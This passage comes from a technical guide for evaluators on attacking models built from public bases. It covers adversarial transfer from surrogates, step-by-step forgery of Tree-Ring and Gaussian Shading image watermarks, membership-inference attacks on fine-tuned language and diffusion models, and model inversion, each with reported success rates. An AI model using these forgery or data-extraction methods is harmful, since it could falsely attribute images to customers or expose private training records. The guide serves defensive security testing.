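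In some cases where the surrogate and target were closely related, an ordinarily trained surrogate worked better than an adversarially trained one. Attacks built on the small DenseNet121 reduced an ordinarily trained DenseNet201 to 8.5% accuracy when the DenseNet121 was also ordinarily trained, but only to 12.0% when it was adversarially trained. The same happened with two EfficientNets and two vision transformers. The seller knows the marketplace's base model, so she should probably start with that as her surrogate. Someone attacking an unidentified classifier should also try an adversarially trained surrogate.

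### A test with the true base, a sibling and an unrelated model

The evaluator can find out how much the base model helps an attacker by running the same attacks from three kinds of surrogate. The marketplace's evaluator would use:

| Surrogate | What to prepare |
|---|---|
| True base | The public encoder alone, and two copies with new heads, one with only the head trained and one with the whole model trained |
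| Sibling | A public classifier that another developer fine-tuned from the same encoder |
| Unrelated models | Several classifiers of similar accuracy built on other bases, including one with adversarial training |

Testing with one unrelated model is not enough to show whether attacks carry over. When Lei and colleagues trained their attack on one encoder and used it on another, the success rate ranged from 4% to almost 100%, even though all the encoders had the same architecture and pre-training data.

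1. Select about 1,000 photographs that the target labels correctly, and record how many it got wrong. With 1,000 photographs, the margin of error on a success rate is about 3 percentage points either way.
2. Train the new heads on photographs an outsider could get, not on the marketplace's own.
3. Run the same attacks on every surrogate, with the same limit on pixel changes and the same running time. Check that each attack fools its own surrogate, since a failure there may be a bug.
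4. Send each finished photograph to the target once, and calculate a separate success rate for each surrogate. Also count the photographs for which at least one surrogate succeeded, and how many uploads that took.
5. For comparison, add random noise of the same size to the photographs, and run a white-box attack on the fine-tuned weights. The noise shows how fragile the target is without any attack, and the white-box result shows roughly how much damage a well-informed attacker could do.
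6. If the threat model allows queries, start a query attack from the photographs that failed, and compare the number of queries with a start from the originals.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The true base does much better than the unrelated models | The shared base gives the attacker an advantage, and a different base might reduce it |
| All the surrogates do well | The target has weaknesses common to many models, so hiding or changing the base would help little |
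| The sibling does better than the true base | Fine-tuning brings a surrogate closer to the target, so the attacker gains by training her own |
| All the surrogates do badly but the white-box attack does well | The target is still vulnerable, and a better transfer method or a query attack might succeed |

Researchers have also found that fine-tuned language models can keep weaknesses from their base models. The support company's evaluator can make the same comparison with written requests, using the base weights, the base developer's own chat model and an unrelated open-weight model.

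## Testing image watermarks that rely on a secret generative model

Some security measures, including several watermarks for AI-generated images, work only if the attacker does not have the target model. Attackers have defeated these watermarks using public models unrelated to the target.

An image watermark is a hidden signal that a service puts into the pictures it generates so that it can later check whether its model made a picture, or which customer asked for it. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, distinguish robustness from security. A robust watermark survives changes to the picture, such as compression, cropping or a deliberate attempt to remove it. A secure watermark is one that only authorised people can add. Forgery means putting a service's watermark on a picture the service did not make.

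Suppose an illustration service downloads a public image generator, fine-tunes it on anime, and adds a watermark to each picture that identifies the customer. A customer posts a drawing of a cat online. An attacker copies its watermark onto a real news photograph, and the service's detector reports that the photograph is AI-generated and that this customer made it.

### How the mark gets into a picture

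Most diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, now have three parts. The encoder compresses a picture into a smaller set of numbers called a latent. Stable Diffusion 2.1, for example, turns the 786,432 values in a 512 by 512 colour picture into 16,384 numbers. The denoiser takes a noisy latent and predicts what it would look like without the noise. The decoder turns a latent back into a picture.

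To make a picture, the model fills a latent with random noise, removes the noise in perhaps 50 small steps guided by the prompt, and decodes the result. With DDIM, a common method, the steps add no further randomness, so the starting noise and the prompt determine the picture. The service can also run the steps backwards, which is called inversion. It encodes a finished picture and uses the denoiser to estimate the starting noise. This works approximately even without the prompt.

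Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading hide a mark in the starting noise without changing the model's weights. The mark affects which details appear in the picture and how they are arranged, so researchers call these schemes semantic watermarks.

Tree-Ring writes a pattern of rings into the noise's frequencies (the strengths of the waves that add up to the noise). The detector inverts a picture and measures how closely the frequencies match the pattern. It calculates a p-value, the probability that an unmarked picture would match at least as well, and reports a watermark if the p-value is low enough. Tree-Ring can detect a watermark but can't identify which customer it belongs to.

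Gaussian Shading can identify the customer, because it carries a message of 256 bits.

1. The service repeats the message 64 times, which gives one bit for each of the 16,384 numbers in the latent.
2. It encrypts these bits with a new key for each picture, so they look random.
3. It draws the starting noise at random, but makes each number negative where the encrypted bit is 0 and positive where it is 1.

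The result has the same distribution as ordinary noise. To read the message, the detector inverts the picture, decrypts the signs, and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit. Even if the inversion were so poor that only 55% of the signs came back correctly, the vote would still get about 79% of the message's bits right, assuming the errors were independent.

### The assumption that secrecy prevents forgery

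To copy the mark, an attacker has to reproduce the starting noise, and the obvious way to find it is to run the target model backwards. According to *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024), semantic watermarks therefore require the service to keep its model secret. Gaussian Shading's encryption does not prevent copying, because the attacker can copy the encrypted signs without reading them, and the service will decrypt them with its own key.

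Under Kerckhoffs' principle, which Cao and colleagues apply to watermarks, only the key should need to stay secret. These schemes also rely on keeping the model secret, but a secret model gives weaker protection than a secret key. Knowing one randomly chosen key doesn't help an attacker guess another, but one image generator can resemble another because both learn the same task from similar pictures, and their developers often reuse the same encoder. An unrelated model's inversion will contain errors, but the detector tolerates errors because it has to recognise pictures that people have compressed or edited.

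### Forgery from one marked picture

Müller and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the surrogate, gave the attacker one watermarked image from the target, and tested two kinds of forgery. In imprinting, the attacker gradually alters an existing image until the surrogate inverts it to nearly the same noise as the watermarked one. In reprompting, she uses the noise the surrogate recovered from the watermarked image to generate a new image with her own prompt.

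The targets ranged from a model closely related to the surrogate to one very different from it. SD2.1-Anime is the researchers' own fine-tuned version of the surrogate, much like the illustration service's model. SDXL is a later Stable Diffusion model. PixArt-Σ and FLUX.1 have a different architecture from the surrogate, and FLUX.1 also has a very different encoder. The table shows the share of forgeries that each target's detector accepted.

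| Target | Gaussian Shading, imprinting | Tree-Ring, imprinting | Gaussian Shading, reprompting | Tree-Ring, reprompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD2.1-Anime | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SDXL | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.96 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

The imprinting results are for 100 pictures per target after 150 steps of alteration. The reprompting results are also for 100 marked pictures per target, but a picture counted as a success if any of nine attempts against Gaussian Shading, or three against Tree-Ring, passed. With one attempt each, reprompting against FLUX.1 succeeded 66% of the time for Gaussian Shading and 13% for Tree-Ring. Every Gaussian Shading forgery that passed also pointed to the customer whose picture the attacker had copied.

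### False positives and the gap between the schemes

A forgery rate is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate, which is the share of unmarked pictures the detector wrongly reports as marked. The false-positive rate was 1% for Tree-Ring, so about one unmarked picture in 100 would have passed without any attack. For Gaussian Shading it was one in a million.

That low rate must also allow for the number of customers. If each comparison with one customer's message has a false-positive rate p, the rate for N customers is:

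1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is one in a million and there are 100,000 customers, the detector would wrongly match nearly 10% of unmarked pictures to a customer. Müller and colleagues therefore required about 71% of the 256 bits to match, instead of the 65% that would be enough for a single message, and the forgeries still passed.

Tree-Ring's low rates on FLUX.1 are likely due to a weaker mark, not a stricter threshold, since Tree-Ring had the more lenient test. Tree-Ring marks one of the channels (layers of numbers) that make up a latent. FLUX.1 has 16 channels and the other models have four, so the mark takes up a smaller share of the latent on FLUX.1. Gaussian Shading marks every channel, and on FLUX.1 the researchers repeated each bit 256 times instead of 64. This repetition helps a genuine mark survive editing, but it also helps a forged mark survive an inexact surrogate.

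The Tree-Ring result for FLUX.1 also depends on the attacker having only one marked picture. An older attack averages many pictures that carry the same mark, which blurs their content and leaves the pattern. With 5,000 such pictures, it forged the Tree-Ring mark on FLUX.1 90% of the time. It never worked against Gaussian Shading in these tests. Earlier studies reported that it did, but they used the same encryption key for every picture. Reusing a key can defeat a correct design, so an evaluator should check how the service handles keys in practice.

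### The cost in image quality

Imprinting visibly damages some pictures. After 150 steps, its forgeries had an average PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how closely two pictures match) of about 20 decibels, which is a typical pixel error of about a tenth of the full brightness range. Much of this error comes from slightly shifted edges, which people may not notice, but small faces and text can become distorted. Müller and colleagues show that an attacker can protect such areas by leaving them unaltered.

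An attacker can forge a watermark with less damage to the image when the target model is similar to the attacker's own. After 20 steps, 99% of Gaussian Shading forgeries passed the watermark check on SDXL, compared with 26% on FLUX.1. A single success rate does not show this difference, so the evaluator should report success at several levels of damage and show the forgeries to people who have not seen the originals.

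### Which models can stand in for the target

To find out how similar the surrogate must be to the target, Müller and colleagues tried reprompting with all 49 surrogate-target pairings of seven models. Attacks among Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and a heavily fine-tuned relative, Waifu Diffusion, forged Gaussian Shading marks with nearly 100% of the bits correct. Attacks also transferred well to and from Mitsua Diffusion One and Common Canvas, which were trained from scratch on different pictures.

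The encoders explain part of this. Common Canvas and Stable Diffusion 2.1 appear to have identical encoders, since all the encoder weights match to within a thousandth, so "trained from scratch" did not mean that every part was new. The encoders of SDXL and PixArt-Σ also produce similar latents. Attacks generally worked better between models with similar encoders, but forgeries also transferred easily between Mitsua and Common Canvas, whose encoders behave quite differently. Replacing only the encoder may therefore not protect a service.

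More fine-tuning does not solve the problem either. When the researchers trained SD2.1-Anime for longer, the forgeries became less accurate, but their accuracy levelled off after about 4,000 training steps, and they still passed most detection thresholds.

### Raising the threshold

If the service required a match close enough to exclude the forgeries, it would also miss many genuine watermarked pictures that had been edited in ordinary ways. Müller and colleagues tested edits including compression, added noise, a three-degree rotation and slight cropping, and found that the scores of the edited pictures overlapped with those of the forgeries. Some forgeries even scored as well as unedited genuine pictures.

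They report this comparison for SD2.1-Anime and PixArt-Σ. On FLUX.1, imprinted forgeries matched about 81% of the Gaussian Shading message on average, while unedited genuine pictures matched almost all of it. A service that used FLUX.1 and needed to recognise only unedited pictures might therefore find a threshold that separates the two. Few services could limit themselves to unedited pictures, since social media sites routinely compress and resize pictures.

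### When the image encoder is enough

*Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image* (Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forge watermarks without a denoiser. The attacker has one marked picture and a public image encoder. She makes small changes to another picture until the encoder gives it a latent close to that of the marked one. When the service inverts the two latents, it gets similar starting noise.

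The attack works because the same starting noise can produce many pictures, depending on the prompt. The detector doesn't have the prompt, so it inverts every picture with an empty one. As a result, a whole region of latents maps to the same mark, and the attacker only needs to get her picture into that region.

As evidence for the region, Jain and colleagues found a flat boundary that perfectly separated the latents of 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked pictures. This is weak evidence on its own, because a flat boundary can separate almost any 2,000 points when each has 16,384 coordinates. Stronger evidence is that moving an unmarked latent across the boundary could make the detector report a mark.

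The tests used 200 pairs of pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, always with the encoder from version 1.4. The ranges cover both targets and three limits on how much the picture could change. RingID and WIND are later schemes that also mark the starting noise.

| Scheme | Forgeries that passed |
|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 79% to 94% |
| RingID | 100% |
| WIND | 98% to 100% |
| Gaussian Shading | 97% to 100% |

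The false-positive rate for Tree-Ring was 5% here, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The forgeries were closer to the original pictures than imprinted ones were, with typical pixel errors of about 2% to 4% of the brightness range.

Both targets were versions of Stable Diffusion, and Müller and colleagues found that the encoders of versions 1.5 and 2.1 produce very similar latents. The experiment therefore shows that a shared or similar encoder is enough for forgery. It is much weaker evidence about a target like FLUX.1. But models often share an encoder, for example when a developer fine-tunes only the denoiser, as with SD2.1-Anime.

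Jain and colleagues suggest that watermarks added by a fine-tuned decoder would better resist their attack, because the attacker would need a similar decoder. But these watermarks survive ordinary image changes less well.

Both groups also removed watermarks, but their results differ on which scheme is easier to erase. Jain and colleagues removed Tree-Ring marks from at least 94% of images and Gaussian Shading marks from 11% to 70%. After 100 steps, Müller and colleagues had erased every Gaussian Shading mark, but 41% of the Tree-Ring marks on PixArt-Σ were still detectable. An evaluator who ran only one of these attacks could recommend the wrong scheme.

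### Defences from 2026

*Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (Zhu, Wang and Gao, 2026) proposes ISTS, a scheme that varies the mark with a picture's content. The service first generates an unmarked picture and sorts it into one of 1,024 groups by subject. The group determines where in the latent's frequencies the mark goes and at which denoising step the service adds it. If an attacker copies a mark from a drawing of a cat to a news photograph, the detector checks the location assigned to the photograph's group and probably finds no mark there.

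The attacker could use the target model itself as the surrogate, which is a harder test of the watermark than using an unrelated model. The next table shows how many forgeries passed at a false-positive rate of 1%. Shallow Diffuse and SEAL are other recent watermarking schemes.

| Scheme | Imprinting | Encoder only |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 73% | 48% |
| Gaussian Shading | 100% | 100% |
| Shallow Diffuse | 11% | 55% |
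| SEAL | 48% | 4% |
| ISTS | 0% | 37% |

ISTS is best when judged by the higher figure in each row, with 37% compared with 48% for SEAL. Each test used only 100 pictures, so the gap could be due to chance, but SEAL also fails when someone blurs or crops the picture.

The attacker in this test has the exact model but does not know how the watermark works. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it, could look for a marked picture with the same subject as the one she wants to forge, since the two would probably belong to the same group. Zhu and colleagues suggest secretly shuffling the groups' settings and argue that an attacker could not guess the shuffle among 2¹⁰²⁴ possibilities. But she would have to try at most 1,024 settings for any one picture, and none if both pictures are in the same group.

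Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CSGuard*, replace the secret model with a secret that the service chooses at random. Each customer gets a private matrix A. Partway through generation, the service multiplies the current estimate of the finished latent, z, by A and stores the result, y. In each later step it makes the smallest change to z that keeps this equation true:

A z = y

The detector applies the same constraint when it inverts the picture. Someone without A cannot invert the picture correctly, so she recovers the wrong starting noise. CSGuard reduced the success rate of reprompting from 100% to 28.12%, and the detector still recognised every genuine picture.

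A random matrix is a better secret than a model, because knowing other matrices does not help an attacker guess it and the service can issue a new one after a leak. Even so, more than a quarter of the forgeries passed. Lai and colleagues assume an attacker who has her own diffusion models but knows neither the target nor the details of the watermark. They designed their method to counter reprompting, so an evaluator should also try the encoder-only attack, which skips the attacker's inversion.

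### A test for the illustration service

The evaluator should give the simulated attacker the public base model, its encoder, an unrelated generator, a description of the watermark and one watermarked image from another customer. She should withhold the encryption keys and the fine-tuned weights, then run imprinting, reprompting and the encoder-only attack. She should also repeat the attacks with the fine-tuned weights. The change in forgery rate shows how much the model's secrecy protects the watermark.

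For comparison, she also needs unmarked pictures, including some straight from the surrogate, to check whether the false-positive rate is as low as the service believes. She needs genuine marked pictures too, edited in all the ways the service promises to tolerate, to find out how far the service could raise the threshold.

The evaluator should also describe the attacker's access to the detector. If anyone can upload a picture and learn whether it carries the watermark, an attacker can check her forgery every few steps and stop as soon as it passes, which minimizes the damage to the picture. If only the service's staff can run the detector, she has to decide in advance how much to alter the picture, and may ruin it or stop too soon.

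## Testing what a fine-tuned generative model reveals about its training data

An attacker who has the public base model can also use it to investigate the private records a company used for fine-tuning. Someone who wants to know whether Mr Harris's complaint is among the support company's records could check how probable the company's model finds its text. A high probability may only mean that the complaint uses common phrases, but she can correct for that by comparing it with the base model's probability for the same text. The attacks described here assume an honest supplier, but a supplier can alter a base model so that the models built on it leak more.

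### The base model as a reference

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the earlier ones, so the logarithm of that probability is the sum of the token log-probabilities. Fine-tuning on a record usually makes that record more probable. The attacker measures the change by comparing the two models:

s(x) = log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_base(x)

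In this invented example, a log-probability closer to zero means a more likely text.

| Text | Fine-tuned model | Base model | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank you for contacting us. How can I help you today?" | −24 | −26 | 2 |
| Mr Harris's complaint, which is in the training data | −25 | −61 | 36 |
| A similar complaint that is not in the training data | −52 | −60 | 8 |

The company's model gives the greeting and Mr Harris's complaint almost the same probability, so an attacker without the base model could not tell which one was private. The base model gave the greeting a high probability because the web is full of similar sentences, and fine-tuning made it only about seven times as likely. The complaint was very unlikely before fine-tuning, and its score of 36 is hard to explain unless the company trained the model on it.

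The third row shows why the attacker can't treat every positive score as proof that a text was in the training data. Fine-tuning also teaches a model how customers write and which products they own, so the model assigns a higher probability to other customers' complaints too. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, measured this by fine-tuning an open model, Pythia-2.8B, on 10,000 educational texts. The average score per token was 0.393 for members (texts in the training data) and 0.331 for non-members from the same source, so most of the increase had nothing to do with membership.

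### What the interface must return

The attacker can calculate the base model's half of the score on her own computer. For the other half, she needs the interface to return the log-probability of every token in a text she supplies. Log-probabilities for the model's own reply are not enough, because the model may reply with different words. Chen and colleagues point out that vLLM, a common program for running language models on a server, has an option that returns the log-probabilities she needs. If a company leaves this option on, she needs only one query per record.

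The support company's interface returns only the five most likely tokens at each position of a reply. But it allows prefill, so the customer can enter the first 20 tokens of a complaint, request one more token, and look for the complaint's real 21st token among the five. Checking a 200-token complaint this way would take about 200 queries.

A customer who sees log-probabilities for only the top five tokens would still miss some of the correct ones. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) tested a fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on news articles and found that the correct token was outside the top five at about 26% of positions. At those positions, the customer would know only that the correct token's log-probability was no higher than the fifth token's. The evaluator should therefore run the attack once with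 complete log-probabilities, calculated from the weights, and once with only what the interface returns.

### Why averages mislead

The attacker picks a threshold and treats every record that scores above it as a member. The true-positive rate is the share of members she identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members she wrongly calls members. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

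A low AUC can hide serious leaks. If an attack identifies 1% of members with certainty and guesses about the rest, its AUC is only 0.505, but those members have lost their privacy. A high AUC can also exaggerate the danger. In one test by Ilić and colleagues, on emails from the energy company Enron, the AUC was 0.886, yet the attack found only 3.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. In another, on news articles, the AUC was lower, at 0.840, but the attack found 17.6%.

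The false-positive rate matters because most candidates are usually non-members. Suppose an insurer tests 1,000 people, 10 of whom are in a clinic's training data. An attack with a true-positive rate of 82.6% and a false-positive rate of 1% would correctly name about eight patients and wrongly name about ten other people. A stricter threshold, with rates of 33.1% and 0.1%, would name about three patients and one other person. The strongest attack in the next table achieved both pairs of rates against GPT-2 on news articles.

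### Attacks with and without the base model

Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 10,000 passages each and tried to distinguish these passages from 10,000 others in the same data set. The table shows the true-positive rate of three attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. The first attack uses only the fine-tuned model's probability, the second uses s divided by the number of tokens, and the third uses a more selective comparison with the base model.

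| Data and model | Probability alone | Score s per token | Error-position score |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum news articles, GPT-2 | 5.5% | 14.7% | 82.6% |
| WikiText encyclopedia articles, GPT-2 | 4.1% | 5.2% | 66.3% |
| AG News articles, Llama-2-7B | 1.6% | 3.8% | 46.7% |
| PubMed abstracts, DeepSeek-8B | 3.1% | 28.8% | 46.4% |
| Enron emails, DeepSeek-8B | 2.9% | 2.7% | 3.3% |

The third attack uses only the error positions, where the fine-tuned model's most likely token is not the one in the text. It adds up the increases in log-probability from the base model to the fine-tuned one at these positions and divides by the sum of the decreases. It uses these positions because each training step raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. This factor is only 0.05 when p is 0.95, but 0.98 when p is 0.02. Training raises the scores of a member's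 tokens directly, while a non-member benefits only from what the model learned from other records.

Chen and colleagues also found that averaging over a whole text loses information. Fine-tuning makes a few tokens, often technical terms that appear throughout the data set, much more likely in members and non-members alike, and these tokens can dominate the average. Their attack slides windows of 2 to 40 tokens along the text and counts how often the fine-tuned model gives the window a higher probability than the base model does. Across eleven data sets, its average true-positive rate at 1% false positives was 14.6%, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier attack.

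Access to the base model does not always improve an attack. On the Enron emails, for example, the score s did no better than the probability alone. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no base model. It places a similar text before the record and measures how much more likely the record becomes. The increase is small if the model has already learned the record. On news articles, this attack found 51.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 19.5% for ReCaLL, an earlier attack that also works without a reference model. An evaluator should therefore run attacks that use the base model and attacks that do not.

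The attacker also doesn't need the exact base model. Ilić and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned GPT-2-XL and obtained an AUC of 0.895 using the original GPT-2-XL as the reference, 0.864 using a version fine-tuned on encyclopedia articles, and 0.789 using the much smaller DistilGPT2. Hiding the name of the base model would therefore reduce the leakage without stopping it. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also names the pre-trained base as the ideal reference for attacking models that fill in masked words.

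### Members and non-members from the same source

Suppose the support company's evaluator uses complaints from 2025 as members and complaints from 2026 as non-members. An attack could then appear to work by recognising the products on sale in each year. She still wouldn't know whether an outsider could tell which of two complaints from the same week was in the training data.

The best solution is to set aside a random sample of records before fine-tuning and use them as non-members. The evaluator should first check these for near-copies of training records, because a near-copy will behave like a member. She can then try to separate the groups with a simple classifier that uses the words in each record but never queries the target. If this classifier does better than chance, the groups differ in ways unrelated to the model. Chen and colleagues included such a control, and its AUC was about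 0.5.

Text length can also cause errors. When Ilić and colleagues did not restrict length, the non-members their attack wrongly labelled as members averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members, while the members it missed were longer than average. The support company should therefore report results for short messages and long complaints separately.

### Fine-tuned image generators

A diffusion model does not give a picture a simple probability, so the attacker needs another comparison. *Noise as a Probe* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model to estimate a picture's starting noise by inversion, as watermark forgers do. The fine-tuned model then generates a new picture from this noise and the original picture's caption. If the new picture is very close to the original, the original was probably in the training data.

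The attack works because the usual way of adding noise during training never fully erases the picture. A fine-tuned model can learn to connect the faint traces that remain with its training pictures. It also represents pictures mostly as the base model does, so noise calculated with the base model is still useful.

Lian and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on four data sets, drawing members and non-members from the same distribution. For comparison, they generated pictures from the captions and random noise, without the base model. The table gives true-positive rates at a 1% false-positive rate.

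| Data set | Members and non-members | Random noise | Noise from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | 416 and 417 | 6.5% | 14.0% |
| Text-to-image-2M | 500 and 500 | 10.5% | 21.6% |
| MS-COCO | 2,500 and 2,500 | 7.0% | 21.8% |
| Flickr | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5.0% | 16.0% |

The Pokémon row is the least reliable, because 1% of 417 non-members is only about four pictures. The others also depend on the attacker having the right caption. When Lian and colleagues used automatically written captions for MS-COCO instead, the rate fell from 21.8% to 5.6%.

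This attack works only if customers can supply their own starting noise. Software libraries for diffusion models often allow this, but a website that accepts only a prompt does not. The illustration service's evaluator should check which settings customers can control before deciding that the attack applies.

Someone with more access can learn more. In *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, Cha, Murata and Takida (2026) query the denoiser directly with different captions and measure whether moving towards each new prediction makes the error larger or smaller. Their method could tell training examples from other data early in fine-tuning, when the plain denoising error was still almost useless for this. A company that checks only the plain error after a short training run could wrongly conclude that its model had memorised nothing.

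### When the attacker has no base model

Before public base models were common, an attacker could build a substitute from the target's outputs. In *LOGAN* (2017), Hayes, Melis and colleagues attacked image generators this way. They trained a local generative adversarial network on pictures collected from the target. In this network, a generator makes pictures, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from the target's. The attacker then gives candidate photographs to the discriminator. If the target has memorised some of its training photographs, its outputs resemble those more than other photographs, and the discriminator tends to give them higher scores.

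This approach takes many queries and a lot of training, and the local model can learn only what appears in the outputs. An attacker with the base model avoids most of that work. Ilić and colleagues tried something similar for language models, fine-tuning a fresh copy of the base model on the target's replies and using it as the reference. The AUC was 0.891, compared with 0.895 for the original base model, so the extra training did not improve the result.

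LOGAN is still relevant to a closed model with no related public model. The evaluator should count the pictures used to train the local generator toward the query budget, even though the attacker sends no further queries when testing each candidate.

Membership inference can also help extract training data. The support company's customer could write the openings of many imagined complaints, have the model continue each one, and use the score s to select the continuations most likely to be real records. A low false-positive rate is especially useful here because she may have to search through thousands of invented ones.

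### Leakage of the base model's own training data

Queries to a downstream model can also reveal what its base model was trained on. Xin, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Inside the Black Box* using BERT and three similar language encoders, which turn text into numbers for another layer to classify. They added new layers to each encoder, fine-tuned each combined model for tasks such as finding names in a text, and gave the attacker only the final outputs.

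The attacker starts with some texts that she knows were in the pre-training data and others that she believes were not. She sends both to the downstream model and trains a small network to predict from its outputs which texts were members of the pre-training data. When the network classified a text as a member, it was right about 77% of the time on BERT-based models for text classification, and about 87% of the time on those for finding names or answering questions. It found between 79% and 87% of the members.

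These results are hard to interpret because the two groups came from different sources. The members were from Wikipedia and a collection of books, while the non-members included film reviews and sentences written to test grammar, so the network may partly have learned to recognise film reviews. Xin and colleagues also tested non-members that another language model had made by rephrasing training texts. This keeps the subject the same but introduces a new difference, since a machine wrote the non-members.

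The equal numbers of members and non-members also make the attack look more precise than it would be in practice. On the name-finding task, the false-positive rate works out to about 13%. If only one candidate text in 100 were a member, about 94% of the texts the attack identified as members would be non-members.

Pre-training data is generally harder to detect than fine-tuning data, because the developer uses far more of it and usually repeats each text fewer times. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for images, and attributes the high accuracy of many earlier tests to how strongly models memorise small fine-tuning sets. A tester can therefore infer little about the base model's web text from a high success rate on the support records, or about the support records from a failure on the web text.

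### Reconstructing a classifier's training images

A public image generator can help an attacker even when the target is not generative. Suppose an office's face-recognition system returns a probability for each employee. An attacker could search for the picture with the highest probability for "Harris", but if she changes pixels one by one, she will probably end up with meaningless patterns that happen to fool the classifier. A pre-trained face generator, G, restricts the search to realistic faces. It turns a list of numbers, z, into a picture, so she looks for:

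z* = the z that maximizes log P(Harris | G(z))

The attacker's reconstruction is G(z*). If she has the classifier's weights, she can calculate how to change z. If she sees only probabilities, she can make small random changes to z and compare the results, much as query attacks do with pixels. Searching over z is easier than searching over pixels, because z may have a few hundred numbers while a photograph has hundreds of thousands.

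This usually produces a typical face for the label instead of a particular training photograph. That can still be a serious leak if the label covers one person, but it reveals almost nothing private for a label such as "dog".

The generator fills in every detail that the classifier leaves open, so a sharp, convincing face is not evidence of leakage. The evaluator should use a separate face-recognition model to compare the result with real photographs of Harris. She should also repeat the attack on a classifier trained without him and make sure that his photographs are not in the generator's training set, because otherwise the likeness could come from the generator.

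### What released weights add

If a company publishes its fine-tuned weights or someone steals them, the attacker no longer depends on the interface. She can calculate every log-probability for as many records as she likes and study how fine-tuning changed the weights.

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the change from a model's base weights to its fine-tuned weights to choose public texts that could replace the unknown training data. For each text, they calculated the direction in which training on it would move the base weights. They then looked for a set of texts whose directions, added together, pointed towards the fine-tuned weights.

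In the main test, the fine-tuned model labeled 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The method selected 1,000 of them, and the researchers trained a new classifier on those. For comparison, they trained other classifiers on randomly selected passages and on the real data.

| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| DBPedia, 14 topics | 40% | 60% | 88% |
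| IMDB, positive or negative reviews | 55% | 64% | 81% |

The accuracy figures show that the weights contain useful information about the training data, but Morris and colleagues did not recover the original records. The passages they selected were only slightly more similar in vocabulary to the real AG News data than random passages were. Against the support company, this attack would mainly help a rival train a competing model.

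Privacy is a greater concern if some of the real records are already public. When Morris and colleagues mixed true training texts into the public collection, the texts selected from it became more similar to the real data as the share of true texts increased. An attacker with a large leaked archive might therefore use the weights to find which parts the company had trained on. The evaluator should test this separately from query attacks, since an ordinary customer can't access the fine-tuned weights.

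### Differential privacy and its cost

Developers can reduce leakage by changing less of the model during fine-tuning. Ilić and colleagues identified only 1.5% of the training examples used to fine-tune GPT-2 with LoRA, at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 82.6% when fine-tuning changed all the weights. LoRA protected Llama-2-7B less, reducing the share identified from 99.0% to 17.6%. They tested only one LoRA configuration, and a better attack might identify more.

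Another defence detects memorisation during training and adjusts the training to reduce it. Lian and colleagues found that the defence reduced an older attack's true-positive rate on MS-COCO from 16.8% to 1.9%, but their own attack's rate only from 21.8% to 17.9%.

Differential privacy gives a guarantee against every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by one record, let A be a randomised training method, and let S be any set of models that it could produce. The method is differentially private if:

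P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that adding or removing one record barely changes which models are likely, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. This directly limits membership inference:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

If we ignore δ, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 1% can find at most 2.7% of members when ε is 1, 7.4% when it is 2, 55% when it is 4, and almost all of them when it is 8. A company that says it used differential privacy without giving ε therefore hasn't said how much protection it provides.

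The limit still holds if the attacker has the base model, because the company's private records had no influence on that model. The limit also holds if she obtains the fine-tuned weights. It doesn't protect the data that someone else used to train the base model, so it would not prevent the attack that Xin and colleagues describe.

In each training step of the usual method, the developer calculates a separate gradient for every record in a batch and shortens any that exceed a fixed length, to limit any one record's influence. She then adds random noise to their sum before updating the model. The noise makes the model less accurate, and calculating separate gradients takes more time or memory. Larger batches reduce the loss of accuracy, because the same noise is spread over more records, but a company with only a few thousand records may have to accept either a poor model or a large ε.

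Some of the loss is unavoidable. If only one customer has reported a particular fault, a model that reliably answers questions about it reveals that the report was in its training data. A private model must therefore be worse at rare cases, which may be the ones the support company most wants it to handle.

The company also has to decide what counts as one record. If Mr Harris sent 50 complaints and the guarantee covers each complaint separately, the limit for all 50 together can be as weak as 50ε. To protect customers, the developer should group complaints by customer and limit each group's total influence.

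The evaluator should still attack a model trained with differential privacy, because a successful attack can reveal an error in the software. For example, if the company claims that ε is 1 and the attack reliably finds 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, the guarantee cannot be correct. A failed attack, however, does not show that the true leakage is below the mathematical limit.

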